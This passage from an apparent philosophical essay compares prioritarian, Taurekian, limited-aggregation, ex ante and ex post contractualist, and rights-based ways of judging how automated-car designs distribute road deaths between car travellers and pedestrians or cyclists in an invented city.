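| 1 | 100 | 65 | 68 | Open |
| 1.2 | 102 | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 2 | 110 | 90 | 78 | Cautious |
| 3.33 | 123 | 123 | 91 | Cautious |
| 5 | 140 | 165 | 108 | Cautious |

A weight of 3.33 would be a strong preference for one group, but 1.2 is a modest one. The case for the open design is therefore much weaker when the cautious design is also available.

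### Where a weight could come from

Prioritarianism alone gives walkers and cyclists almost no extra weight in this example. If the victims are alike in age, health and income, a dead cyclist is no worse off than a dead driver, so each death counts the same. A prioritarian could look instead at people's prospects before anyone dies, but these are only slightly worse for cyclists, who have a 99.975 percent chance of surviving the year even under the open design. If life scores 1 and death scores 0, the square-root function makes a walker's or cyclist's safety count about 0.01 percent more than a car traveller's, but it would have to count 20 percent more to favour the cautious design.

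A larger weight would have to come from some other difference between the groups, such as age. The plain sum already counts the 8-year-old's death as 2.4 times as bad as the 50-year-old's, and with square roots the ratio is about 3.3. If many of the pedestrian victims were children, either method could favour the cautious design. But if most were in their late seventies, counting lost years would give pedestrians less weight than drivers, which is the opposite of what most people worried about vulnerable pedestrians want.

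Income is another possibility. Cost-benefit analysts put a monetary value on each person's gains and losses and usually add them up as they stand. That sum shows whether the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Analysts who care about distribution can multiply each amount by a weight before adding:

weighted net benefit = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ, with *a*ᵢ = (*m*/*y*ᵢ)^*η*

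Here *b*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain or loss in money, *y*ᵢ is that person's income, and *m* is the average income. The exponent *η* reflects how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Someone on half the average income has a weight of 2 if *η* is 1, and about 2.8 if *η* is 1.5.

With *η* at 1, walkers and cyclists would get 1.2 times the weight of car travellers if they earned about 17 percent less, and 3.33 times the weight if they earned 70 percent less. But these weights are meant for money, and whether they should apply to deaths depends on how the analyst has valued the deaths. If the analyst values each person's risk by what that person would pay to avoid it, a poor cyclist's death will usually count for less than a rich driver's, because the cyclist can afford to pay less. The income weight helps to correct this. If the analyst has already given every death the same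 value, there is nothing to correct, and adding the weight would treat a poor person's death as worse than a rich person's. That would need a justification, and a prioritarian might argue that the poor person had a worse life.

A critic could also say that walkers and cyclists deserve extra weight because other people have chosen to put them in danger. That may be a good reason to protect them, but it is unrelated to how badly off they are and doesn't establish how large the extra weight should be. Patrick Lin made the same objection to requiring two or three people saved for every new victim. An assessor who cannot justify an exact weight can still report the weights at which the decision changes. In the city, someone who prefers the open design to the cautious one has to argue that a walker's or cyclist's death should count for less than 1.2 times a car traveller's.

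### Fair chances

Some critics object to the way Harsanyi treats fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally good claims to a medicine that only one of them can have. Whether we give it to Ann or toss a coin, one of them gets it and the other does not, and an impartial judge has no reason to care who does. On Harsanyi's assumptions, giving it to Ann is therefore just as good as tossing the coin. The economist Peter Diamond disagreed in 1967, arguing that the coin toss gives Bob "a fair shake". If Diamond is right, we cannot rank policies only by the expected value of their outcomes, and Harsanyi's proof fails.

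In the city, Diamond's objection supports spreading the risk of the 65 deaths evenly, so that everyone faces 6.5 in 100,000. But that is not one of the options, and Diamond gives no rule for how many lives fairness is worth. Someone who cared only about equal chances would prefer having no automated cars, which leaves everyone at 10 in 100,000, to the cautious design, which lowers the risk for car travellers and raises it for nobody. That would be a serious mistake, because 32 more people would die each year.

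Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, doubts that we should equalise chances. If a coin toss made an unequal result fairer, we might have reason to toss again after every result, which seems absurd. Rüger suggests that egalitarians should care about how well off people end up. But this would not help the cyclists much. Whichever groups the victims come from, 65 people die and everyone else survives, so the outcome is about equally unequal.

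### Should the numbers count at all?

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects adding up deaths altogether. In his example, six people will die without a drug. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people think we should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek thinks David could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose their own life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

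Defenders of adding up harms reply that if each person counts equally, five people count for more than one. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position: tossing a coin has some moral value, and perhaps we should do so when the groups are close enough in size, but not every time we must choose whose lives to save. The city's choice between the two designs could be close enough, with 18 car travellers on one side and 15 walkers and cyclists on the other. A coin toss would be harder to justify for the choice between the open design and no automated cars, with 50 on one side and 15 on the other.

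Taurek allows that numbers can matter when people share a resource. He imagines an island threatened by a volcano and a coastguard ship that can reach only one end in time. If the islanders bought the ship together without knowing where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all agree to send it to the larger group, since that rule gives each of them the best chance of rescue. This is close to Harsanyi's reasoning, although Taurek does not think it shows that more deaths are worse. But if most of the islanders live in the north and a few in the south, the southerners can see that the ship will always go north first. Taurek thinks they would not see the rule as weighing their interests equally, and that they might hold out for a different one or for something in return.

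Walkers and cyclists are in the southerners' position, since they already know how they travel. Harsanyi could reply that a moral judgement has to set aside such knowledge, because otherwise everyone would favour whatever suited them. That is a reasonable account of what an impartial official should prefer. But the official can't tell a cyclist who objects that she has agreed to the open design, because she would have agreed only if she had not known that she was a cyclist.

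### Adding only serious claims

Taurek's view is hard to accept when there are far more people on one side. But simply adding up harms is also hard to accept when some are much worse than others, because a utilitarian would let one person die to spare enough others a mild headache. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise, called limited aggregation, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). We may add up people's claims to be helped, but only if each claim is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would be without help.

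Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, offers a test for whether a weaker claim is serious enough to be added up against the strongest one. It is serious enough if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly help themselves instead of the stranger with the strongest claim. Someone may use their own money to prevent their own paraplegia even if the same money could save a stranger's life, but they may not do so to prevent a headache. So preventing enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh saving a life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot.

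In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 64 percent gave this pair of answers. Another 4 percent thought that enough of either harm could outweigh a death, and 31 percent thought that no amount of either could. Most respondents came from philosophy departments and a philosophers' mailing list, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion.

When both sides risk death, limited aggregation gives walkers and cyclists little protection. A car traveller's claim to stay alive is as serious as a cyclist's, so we may add up all the claims. The open design is then preferable because it results in 65 deaths rather than 68.

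Limited aggregation also has the awkward consequence that an option we wouldn't choose can change which of the others we should choose. Suppose we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia, or a billion from losing a finger, and suppose a lost finger is serious enough to compare with paraplegia but not with death. We should then prevent the paraplegia, because the fingers don't count when we could save a life. But if saving the one person were impossible, we might have to save the fingers instead. Voorhoeve compares this to the way a promise can rule out some alternatives even if we end up breaking it to do something better.

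The philosopher Joe Horton raised a further problem, which Hart describes and tries to answer in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On some versions of the view, we should decide in favor of one group in each of two separate choices but against it when we combine them. If so, a regulator might approve two deployments one at a time but have to reject them together.

### Minutes against lives

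The views differ more when the harms are unequal. Suppose automated cars prevented no deaths among car travellers but saved each of them five minutes a day, and still killed 15 more walkers and cyclists a year. If there were 900,000 travellers, each would save about 30 hours a year, or roughly 3,100 years in total. If each of the 15 victims lost 40 years of life, the total loss would be 600 years. A utilitarian who valued an hour saved in traffic as highly as an hour of life would accept the cars. A prioritarian who gave the victims' years more than about five times as much weight would reject them. However large that weight was, though, the time saved would outweigh the lost years if there were enough car travellers.

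Taurek would compare one pedestrian's death with one other person's shorter journeys and probably side with the pedestrian. Voorhoeve's test seems to give the same answer, since nobody may morally let a stranger die to save themselves a few minutes a day.

Rüger sets out an argument against drawing any such line, based on one by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Suppose we can either save one person from certain death or spare a billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death. We should help the billion, because about a thousand of them would otherwise die. But people sensibly take painkillers that carry a very small risk of death, so each of the billion might rather have a headache cured than that risk removed. If so, we should cure the billion headaches rather than remove the risks. And if we should remove the risks rather than save the one person, it seems to follow that we should cure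 the headaches and let that person die.

Rüger thinks the best response is to reject the principle that we should always choose what gives everyone better prospects. A policy could improve each person's prospects and still be unfair to those who die. Harsanyi's proof relies on a version of the same principle, so rejecting it would also undermine his argument for adding up harms and benefits.

In the example of the saved minutes, the verdict also depends on how we measure a claim. If we measure the loss to the people who die, we compare 40 years of life with 30 hours a year, and limited aggregation rules out the trade. But before anyone dies, each walker or cyclist faces only an extra risk of 15 in 100,000 for each year of exposure. Multiplied by 40 years of life, that is an expected loss of about 53 hours. This is close to the 30 hours each car traveller saves, and if both claims count, the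 car travellers' claims prevail because there are more of them. Voorhoeve's principle covers only choices with certain outcomes, so it does not settle which comparison the assessor should make.

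## Asking whether each person could accept the risk

An assessor can describe the harm to the invented city's walkers and cyclists as 15 extra deaths a year, or as an extra yearly risk of 15 in 100,000 for each of them. Someone who adds up harms gets the same total either way. The choice of description matters to contractualists because they compare people's objections one at a time, and dying is grounds for a much stronger objection than running a small risk of dying. They have argued since the late 1990s about which of these objections a policy has to answer.

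Most of them start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains what makes a rejection reasonable. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, so nobody can complain on behalf of a group or object that the total harm would be greater. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle that burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. We should therefore compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option where that complaint is weakest.

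In one of Scanlon's examples, an accident in a television transmitter room leaves a worker called Jones suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to help him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Most people think we should help Jones however many are watching. A contractualist can explain why, since the interruption would harm no single viewer nearly as much as the shocks harm Jones.

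### Measuring the complaints

Everyone knows that Jones will suffer if nobody acts, but nobody can name next year's road victims. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, and Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, both take this approach. They multiply each harm that a person might suffer by its probability:

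expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *h*₁ is the size of the first possible harm and *p*₁ is its probability. A person's complaint against an option is their expected harm under that option minus their expected harm under the alternative. In the city the only harm is death, so we can compare yearly risks.

| Choice | Complaint of each walker or cyclist, per 100,000 | Complaint of each car traveller, per 100,000 | Ex ante verdict |
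|---|---|---|---|
| Open design or no automated cars | 15 against the open design | 5.6 against no automated cars | No automated cars |
| Open design or cautious design | 15 against the open design | 2 against the cautious design | Cautious design |
| Cautious design or no automated cars | None | 3.6 against no automated cars | Cautious design |

The cautious design wins both of its comparisons, and the open design loses both. The ratio of nine car travellers to every walker or cyclist does not affect these results. An extra risk of 15 in 100,000 a year adds up to a 0.6 percent chance of dying over 40 years.

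*Ex post* contractualists imagine that each person can foresee what will happen to them under each option, so someone who will die objects to dying. They do not discount harms by their probability. Sophia Reibetanz defended a version of this view in 1998. Suikkanen and Fried (2015, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*) both find it in Scanlon's book, although Fried mentions a rival reading in which Scanlon was moving towards the *ex ante* view.

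In the city, each option leads to the deaths of some people who would have lived under another. A cyclist who dies only because of the open design loses as much as a driver who dies only because there are no automated cars. Their complaints are equally strong, so comparing people in pairs doesn't show which option to choose.

Scanlon thought numbers could break such a tie. Suppose we can save either one person or two others. If we treated the two sides as evenly balanced, the second of the two could object that their presence had made no difference. Critics have attacked this argument. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the argument has defects but still finds it highly plausible that we should save the two.

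If numbers break ties, the ex post view favours the open design. Compared with having no automated cars, at least 50 car travellers live because of it and at least 15 walkers and cyclists die. Compared with the cautious design, the figures are at least 18 and at least 15. The true numbers could be larger, but the gap between the two sides must equal the difference in total deaths, because anyone who dies under both options has no complaint about the choice between them. So when every harm is a death, an ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties will always agree with someone who simply counts deaths, while one who does not will have to toss a coin, as Taurek would.

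### When everyone's prospects improve

The ex ante view protects the walkers and cyclists and the ex post view does not, which may seem odd, because the ex post view is more protective in the example that contractualists discuss most. Frick imagines that a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.

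On the ex post view, we should compare a child who dies with a child who walks on crutches, and produce the first vaccine. An ex ante contractualist would instead compare each child's prospects. Rüger scores a healthy life as 10, a life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. The first vaccine gives each child an expected score of 8, and the second gives 9.99.

Frick supports the second vaccine by starting with one child. If we were choosing for her alone, we would pick the vaccine that gave her the better prospects. If a second child is in exactly the same position, we should choose the same for him, because what we do for one child doesn't make the other worse off. The same reasoning applies as we add more children, up to a million. We could have told even those who die that we did what was best for them on the information we had.

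An ex post contractualist has to say that imposing the risk becomes impermissible once the group is large enough. The same reasoning would rule out aviation and bridge building, since some people will die because of them, and someone who dies has a stronger complaint than someone whose journey is slower. Scanlon tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that such activities are permissible if people take reasonable precautions, but critics doubted that this would satisfy a victim who could foresee their own death.

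An ex ante contractualist can easily justify policies that improve everyone's prospects. If all the city's residents divided their travel the same way, the open design would make each of them safer, and a regulator could defend it to them for that reason. The cautious design is almost as easy to defend, because car travellers gain and nobody loses.

The open design is harder to defend when walkers and cyclists are a separate group. They can expect to lose, so the regulator cannot tell them that the design is in their own interest. The regulator would have to argue that car travellers would lose even more without it, which is false. Most risky policies are probably more like this than like Frick's vaccine. Steuwer (2021) notes in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that the benefits of the large-scale risks we accept are usually widespread but not universal. For instance, a vaccination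 programme may do nothing for people whose immune systems don't respond to the vaccine, but they still risk its side effects.

An ex ante contractualist can accept a policy with expected losers if each of them loses little enough. Suppose the open design still caused 15 extra deaths among walkers and cyclists, but the city had 300,000 of them to share the risk. Each would face an extra risk of 5 in 100,000, slightly smaller than the reduction in risk for each car traveller, so the open design would now be better than no automated cars. For it to be better than the cautious design, more than 750,000 walkers and cyclists would have to share the risk.

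Spreading the risk can lead to uncomfortable results. The cars described earlier prevent no deaths but save each traveller about 30 hours a year, while each walker or cyclist loses an expected 53 hours of life. If we can compare the two in hours, an ex ante contractualist would reject the cars. But if the cars saved twice as much time, the same contractualist would have to accept the deaths for the sake of shorter journeys. An ex post contractualist would reject the cars in both cases. Scanlon might have objected to measuring lives and minutes on one scale, because he did not think that every complaint is about well-being.

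### The decomposition test

Scanlon had a different worry about discounting harms. Suppose a government picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments produced enough new treatments, the scheme could improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but it would still be wrong to carry it out.

Frick's answer is a *decomposition test*, which prevents a government from defending a series of actions only by how good the whole series looked at the beginning. An assessor could apply it in four steps:

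1. Divide the policy into the separate choices that people will make in carrying it out.
2. For each choice, work out everyone's prospects at the time of that choice.
3. Compare the strongest complaint against going ahead with the strongest complaint against the alternative.
4. Reject the policy if any of its choices fails the comparison.

The draw for the medical experiments might pass, since everyone has a small chance of losing and a large chance of benefiting. But the scheme fails when the doctors start on the first unwilling patient, who then faces certain pain for other people's benefit. The risky vaccine passes because, after the children receive it, nobody makes a further choice to harm the unlucky ones.

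Automated driving involves a long series of choices. Suppose again that the city's residents all travel in the same way and that the regulator approves the open design because it seems safer for everyone. After a year, the company discovers that the cars often fail to recognise wheelchairs. If 5,000 residents use wheelchairs and the cars kill five of them a year, their yearly risk has risen from 10 to 100 in 100,000, while other residents' risk has fallen by only about 4 in 100,000. Leaving the cars on the road unchanged is a new choice, and wheelchair users now have by far the strongest complaint. The company cannot answer it by saying that the cars seemed safer for everyone a year ago.

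Steuwer applies the test to a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Bomber pilots at a base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under a proposed plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown one way with more bombs and no fuel to return. The other half would have stayed on the ground, so each pilot's chance of surviving would have been one in two before the draw. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks that was right, because after the draw the commanders would have been sending particular pilots to certain death. But this means the test rules out a plan that would have saved 25 more of every 100 pilots.

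### What difference does a name make?

Reibetanz argued for the ex post view with a case about a landmine. A hundred labourers are about to start work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but doing so would give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. If we discount the injury by its probability, each labourer's complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz thought this was clearly mistaken, because we know that someone will suffer the whole injury, and it should not matter that we don't know who.

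Frick replies with the case of Clara, a child who must choose between the two vaccines for herself. It makes sense for her to take the risky one, and if she dies she has no complaint. Suppose a million children receive the risky vaccine and one of those who die is in exactly Clara's position. We could give that child a complaint only by adding that somebody was bound to die. But that fact concerns what would have happened to other children, and contractualists allow people to object only on their own behalf. Frick thinks ex post contractualists are in effect adding up complaints across different ways things might have gone.

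Rüger makes the same charge against Frick, using a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of regular glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the regular box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where the glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the hostages. Rüger scores death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and good health as 10. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the regular box, both kinds of contractualist would save her.

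Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the regular box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist now has to let the person in the regular box die. On Rüger's scores, the two choices would be equally good with 21 hostages, and with 20 the contractualist would have to save the person in the regular box. Adding hostages therefore changes the decision without making anyone's injury worse, which Frick calls counting the numbers without aggregating. Still, it is hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could make it right to let Zeta die.

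Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue more generally against relying on what everyone would want before the outcome is known. As Steuwer presents it, people's hypothetical consent matters less if they would give it only because they lack information. A guardian of all 26 hostages doesn't know which one is in the regular box, but knows that one of them would object if fully informed. The guardian should take that objection into account now.

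The example of the boxes also shows how much ex ante complaints depend on how people are described. Steuwer imagines a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, but the doctor doesn't know who has which and must give both the same treatment. If the doctor thinks of them by name, each has the same prospects and they seem to want the same treatment. If the doctor thinks of them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y", whatever helps one harms the other. Steuwer thinks describing them by disease is better, because the doctor knows their interests conflict and should not use ignorance to hide that.

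In the city, a complaint that looks moderate for walkers and cyclists together could be much larger for walkers alone. If the open design kills 20 more of the city's 50,000 walkers and five fewer of its 50,000 cyclists, the average added risk across both groups is 15 in 100,000, but each walker's complaint is 40 in 100,000. Each cyclist's risk falls by 10 in 100,000, a larger benefit than a car traveller gets. We could divide walkers again by age, eyesight or neighbourhood. If we kept dividing until every group contained one person, and we knew each person's fate, the ex ante and ex post views would be the same.

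Frick would consider only what we can find out at a reasonable cost. A company would then have a duty to run a cheap test of whether its sensors recognise wheelchairs, but an expensive test could be optional even if the company knows that some group is in great danger. For James, the answer depends on who is deciding. The chance of killing someone on one trip to a shop may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who knows that people will make thousands of such trips must consider it.

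### People who do not yet exist as victims

The philosopher Michael Otsuka devised a sequence of cases to test whether it matters how a risk arises. In these cases, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. One will cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. The other will expose each of 40 million Californians to a one in 40 million risk of death. Steuwer sets out three versions of the Californian risk and adds a fourth.

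| Case | How Californians might die | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | Certain |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel in the sky drops one ball at random | Certain |
| Guns | Each person faces a separate gun with a one in 40 million chance of firing | 63 percent |
| Gas | A gas has a one in 40 million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone | One in 40 million |

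Every version has one expected death, and every Californian who knows nothing about their own genes would estimate their risk of death at one in 40 million. Otsuka thinks we should spare the Californians in both Dust and Wheel, even though Bob Johnson will lose his leg. If we discounted the harm to each named Californian, Johnson's complaint would be far stronger than any of theirs.

Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. In Dust, somebody in California already has the predisposition and will certainly die if the government releases the cloud. That person has a full complaint, whether or not anyone can name them. In Wheel, nothing has yet determined who will die. Before the wheel spins, every actual Californian faces only a tiny risk, and "the person the ball will hit" does not pick out anyone the government could owe a justification to. Steuwer calls this view *objective ex ante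 contractualism*, because it discounts harms by objective chances and not by probabilities that only reflect our ignorance.

This view avoids Rüger's objection about the glass boxes, since Zeta is already in the regular box whether or not we can see her. It also explains why dooming someone seems worse than exposing them to bad luck. Steuwer borrows the philosopher John Broome's idea that people who lose a lottery have less to complain about if they really could have won.

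The fourth case, Gas, is meant as an objection to ex post contractualism. If ex post contractualists give equal weight to equal numbers of expected deaths, they should treat Gas like Wheel and Guns. But in Gas even the worst-off Californian has only a one in 40 million chance of dying. To protect the Californians rather than Johnson's leg, an ex post contractualist would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints. It would then be hard to explain why we may not add up the television viewers' complaints and leave Jones to suffer.

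Steuwer also shows that an ex post contractualist's answer can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless officials release a chemical that gives each person an independent one in 40 million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is 63 percent across the whole state, but just over 1 percent in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. An ex post contractualist might forbid the state to release the chemical but allow each small county to do so, even though every resident would face the same choice and the same risk.

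Rüger doubts that real chances exist. If the laws of physics determine every event, the ball in Wheel was always going to hit a particular person, and Steuwer's distinction disappears. Steuwer replies that we should look for chance at the level where people make choices. A person can choose to flip a coin but cannot choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, so for the purpose of the decision, the result is a matter of chance.

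On that account most road deaths are matters of chance, and Steuwer's view gives people in the city the same complaints as the ordinary ex ante calculation does. The two differ when a lasting feature of some people puts them in much greater danger. On Steuwer's view, a company that knew its sensors failed to recognise some wheelchairs, but not which models, could not average the risk over all wheelchair users and call it small, because the users whose chairs the sensors miss already exist.

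### When the numbers get large

Fried thinks that contractualists cannot escape adding up harms. On her account, the ex post view rules out nearly everything people do, because any risky practice will have a victim who would have rejected it. The ex ante view allows ordinary activities, but only because it gives roughly the same answers as adding up harms and benefits. People who share the same risks and benefits are in much the same position as Harsanyi's imagined chooser, and will usually prefer the policy with the best total.

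Fried accepts that the two can differ when people know in advance that they are more likely to lose than to gain, but she thinks this is rare for bodily harm because we usually lack the information. An assessor with a before-and-after table has some of that information. The city's walkers and cyclists know that the open design is bad for them, so the ex ante view rejects it even though it has the lowest total harm. Her criticism fits the ex post view better here. Defenders of that view, including Holm (2018) in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, argue that it can still permit socially valuable activities, for example because banning them would also cause deaths. In the city, that argument again requires comparing total deaths.

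The ex ante view has the opposite problem, because it may never give enough weight to the number of people affected. Frick imagines Gareth, a trapped miner who will die without an expensive rescue. The money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, which would save two lives on average. An ex ante contractualist would rescue Gareth, because he faces certain death and each of the others faces only an extra 2 percent risk. Gareth would still have the strongest complaint if there were a million other miners, even though about 20,000 of them would then die, on average, because the money went to his rescue.

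The same thing happens if the city grows. Suppose it had nine million car travellers, each facing the same risks as before, and still only 100,000 walkers and cyclists. The open design would reduce deaths among car travellers from 900 to 400 and raise deaths among walkers and cyclists from 10 to 25. Each person's complaint would be unchanged. If there were no cautious design, an ex ante contractualist would therefore have to refuse the automated cars and let 485 more people die each year.

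Frick accepts that this would be going too far in the mine. He concludes that contractualism covers only part of what makes an act right, and that a large enough loss of life can override a person's complaint. Steuwer similarly compares complaints to rights that may give way to prevent a catastrophe. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could also set their principle aside whenever it gave an unwelcome answer, and that a theory with so many exceptions is not worth much. But an exception for very large losses need not make the theory useless. It would not apply in the original city, where the open design saves only three more lives than the cautious one.

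### Counting both the risk and the death

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by judging policies after the fact, as ex post contractualists do, but letting people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they had to live with. Suppose Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith as the target. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in serious danger. If it fires, Smith has two complaints, one about the danger and one about his death. Contractualists allow one person's complaints to be added together, but not those of different people.

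In Frick's vaccine case, a child who receives the safe vaccine can object to a paralysed leg and to having faced a 100 percent risk of it. A child who dies from the virus after receiving the risky vaccine can object to dying, but to having faced only a 0.1 percent risk of it. If the risk each child faced counts for enough, the first child has the stronger complaint and we should produce the risky vaccine. The view still forbids the forced medical experiments, because the people chosen can object to the pain, the loss of control over their bodies and the danger the scheme created.

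The view leaves open how much the risk should count. Suikkanen presents this as an advantage, since some version of the view will match whatever we believe about such cases. But a theory that can fit any answer is little help to an assessor who does not yet know what to believe.

The city's two designs are easier to compare, because the deaths are equally bad and any weight given to risk will decide between them. A cyclist who dies because of the open design has lived with a yearly risk of 25 in 100,000. A car traveller who dies because the city chose the cautious design has lived with a risk of 6.4 in 100,000. The cyclist has the slightly stronger complaint, so the combined view favours the cautious design. But it would still do so with nine million car travellers, when the open design would save 165 more lives. Suikkanen could avoid this by choosing the design that saves more lives whenever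 complaints are nearly equal, but that would favour the open design in the original city too, where it saves 18 lives and the cautious design saves 15.

Contractualists remain divided between ex ante and ex post views. Scanlon switched to the ex ante view in 2013, crediting an early version of Frick's article, while Otsuka, Holm and Rüger have defended ex post views. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) asks what contractualists should say we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from risky activities that benefit society.

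## Checking whether anyone's rights are violated

Contractualists compare how much each person stands to lose, but a right might hold even if respecting it would make other people lose more. The walkers and cyclists in the invented city have a right not to be killed without justification. Automated cars will never hit most of them, but the open design raises the risk of death for all of them. Even if nobody has a right never to be in an accident, as Patrick Lin pointed out, people might still have a right not to be endangered by others.

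### A right not to be put at risk

A case discussed by Judith Jarvis Thomson suggests that people have a right against being put at risk. Someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. Martin Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) that this has the usual signs of a rights violation. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a passer-by could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it. Since the sleeper comes to no harm, the obvious explanation is that he has a right against the risk itself.

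But nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Someone who makes toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, although the chance may be one in billions, and the neighbour surely has no right to forbid it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why Nozick could not just pick a number. On the traditional view of rights, a thief violates the owner's rights even by taking a penny or a pin. A theory that sets no minimum size for a harm has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability.

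Any threshold would also have odd results. Suppose people had a right only against risks of more than one in 500,000. Someone could take a revolver at random from a pile of 100,000, only one of which had a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fire it at the sleeper's head without violating his rights. Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with his neighbour, she has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has only a one-in-a-million chance, but the chance that somebody will be harmed is about 63 percent. Under the same threshold, dumping the chemical in the river would violate nobody's rights.

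In the city, a threshold would make whether anyone's rights are violated depend too much on how many people share responsibility for a danger. Suppose half a million human drivers together kill ten walkers and cyclists a year. On average, each driver exposes each walker or cyclist to a yearly risk of one in five billion. If a single company ran every automated car, it would expose each walker or cyclist to a risk of one in 4,000 under the open design and one in 10,000 under the cautious design. The company would then violate the rights of 100,000 people even with the cautious design, while the drivers would violate nobody's, although walkers and cyclists would be as safe with the cautious design as with human drivers.

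### If every risk infringes a right

In 1997, McCarthy rejected thresholds and argued that every risk, however small, infringes a right. Philosophers often say that a person *infringes* a right by acting against it, and *violates* it only by doing so without sufficient justification. Suppose you fall ill, and the only way to save your life is to take some of a stranger's large supply of a drug without asking. Taking it infringes the stranger's right, but seems permissible. In McCarthy's view, the risks of daily life are permissible for the same reason. His view also gives a better answer about the river, because dumping the chemical there would infringe a million people's rights, while dumping it in the pond would infringe only one person's.

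Critics reply that if the little pleasure of making toast can outweigh a right, having the right isn't worth much. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible and low-risk roulette is not. Following a suggestion by Thomson, he argued that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast merely foresees one. Smith objects with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play low-risk roulette on a sleeper in exchange for a slice of toast. The man only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly makes his action better. Nozick thought that activities such as driving and mining differ from roulette because they matter to society. Smith doubts this too, since making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters.

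Smith answers that risk depends on what would be normal as well as on what is probable. If the revolver kills the sleeper, nothing unusual need have happened, since loaded guns sometimes fire. If making toast kills a neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as a fault in the wiring. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI systems. When a car whose sensors often miss wheelchairs hits one, the crash needs no further explanation, even if such crashes are rare.

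None of this explains what is bad about a risk that never leads to injury. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that it reduces a person's autonomy. Suppose someone hides a trap on a footpath. A walker who takes another route isn't hurt, but she has lost the option of using that path safely, whether or not she knows about the trap. Cyclists in the city would also lose the option of riding as safely as before. That loss is a good reason to take a risk seriously before anyone gets hurt. But toasters and human drivers also leave people with slightly fewer safe options, so we can't use it to decide which risks people must put up with. Smith thinks treating risk as a kind of harm would only restate the puzzles.

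### The paralysis objection

If every risk infringes a right and no right may be infringed, nobody may drive, heat a house or even make toast. Asking for everyone's consent would not help much because, as Hansson notes, you could veto your neighbour's driving and your neighbour could veto your coal fire, creating "a society of stalemates".

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two ways for rights theorists to avoid the paralysis problem: setting a risk threshold, or allowing people to infringe rights as long as they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis objection looks fatal unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Under a compensation scheme, a driver crossing the city would owe a tiny sum to everyone on the pavement, and collecting it would cost far more than it was worth.

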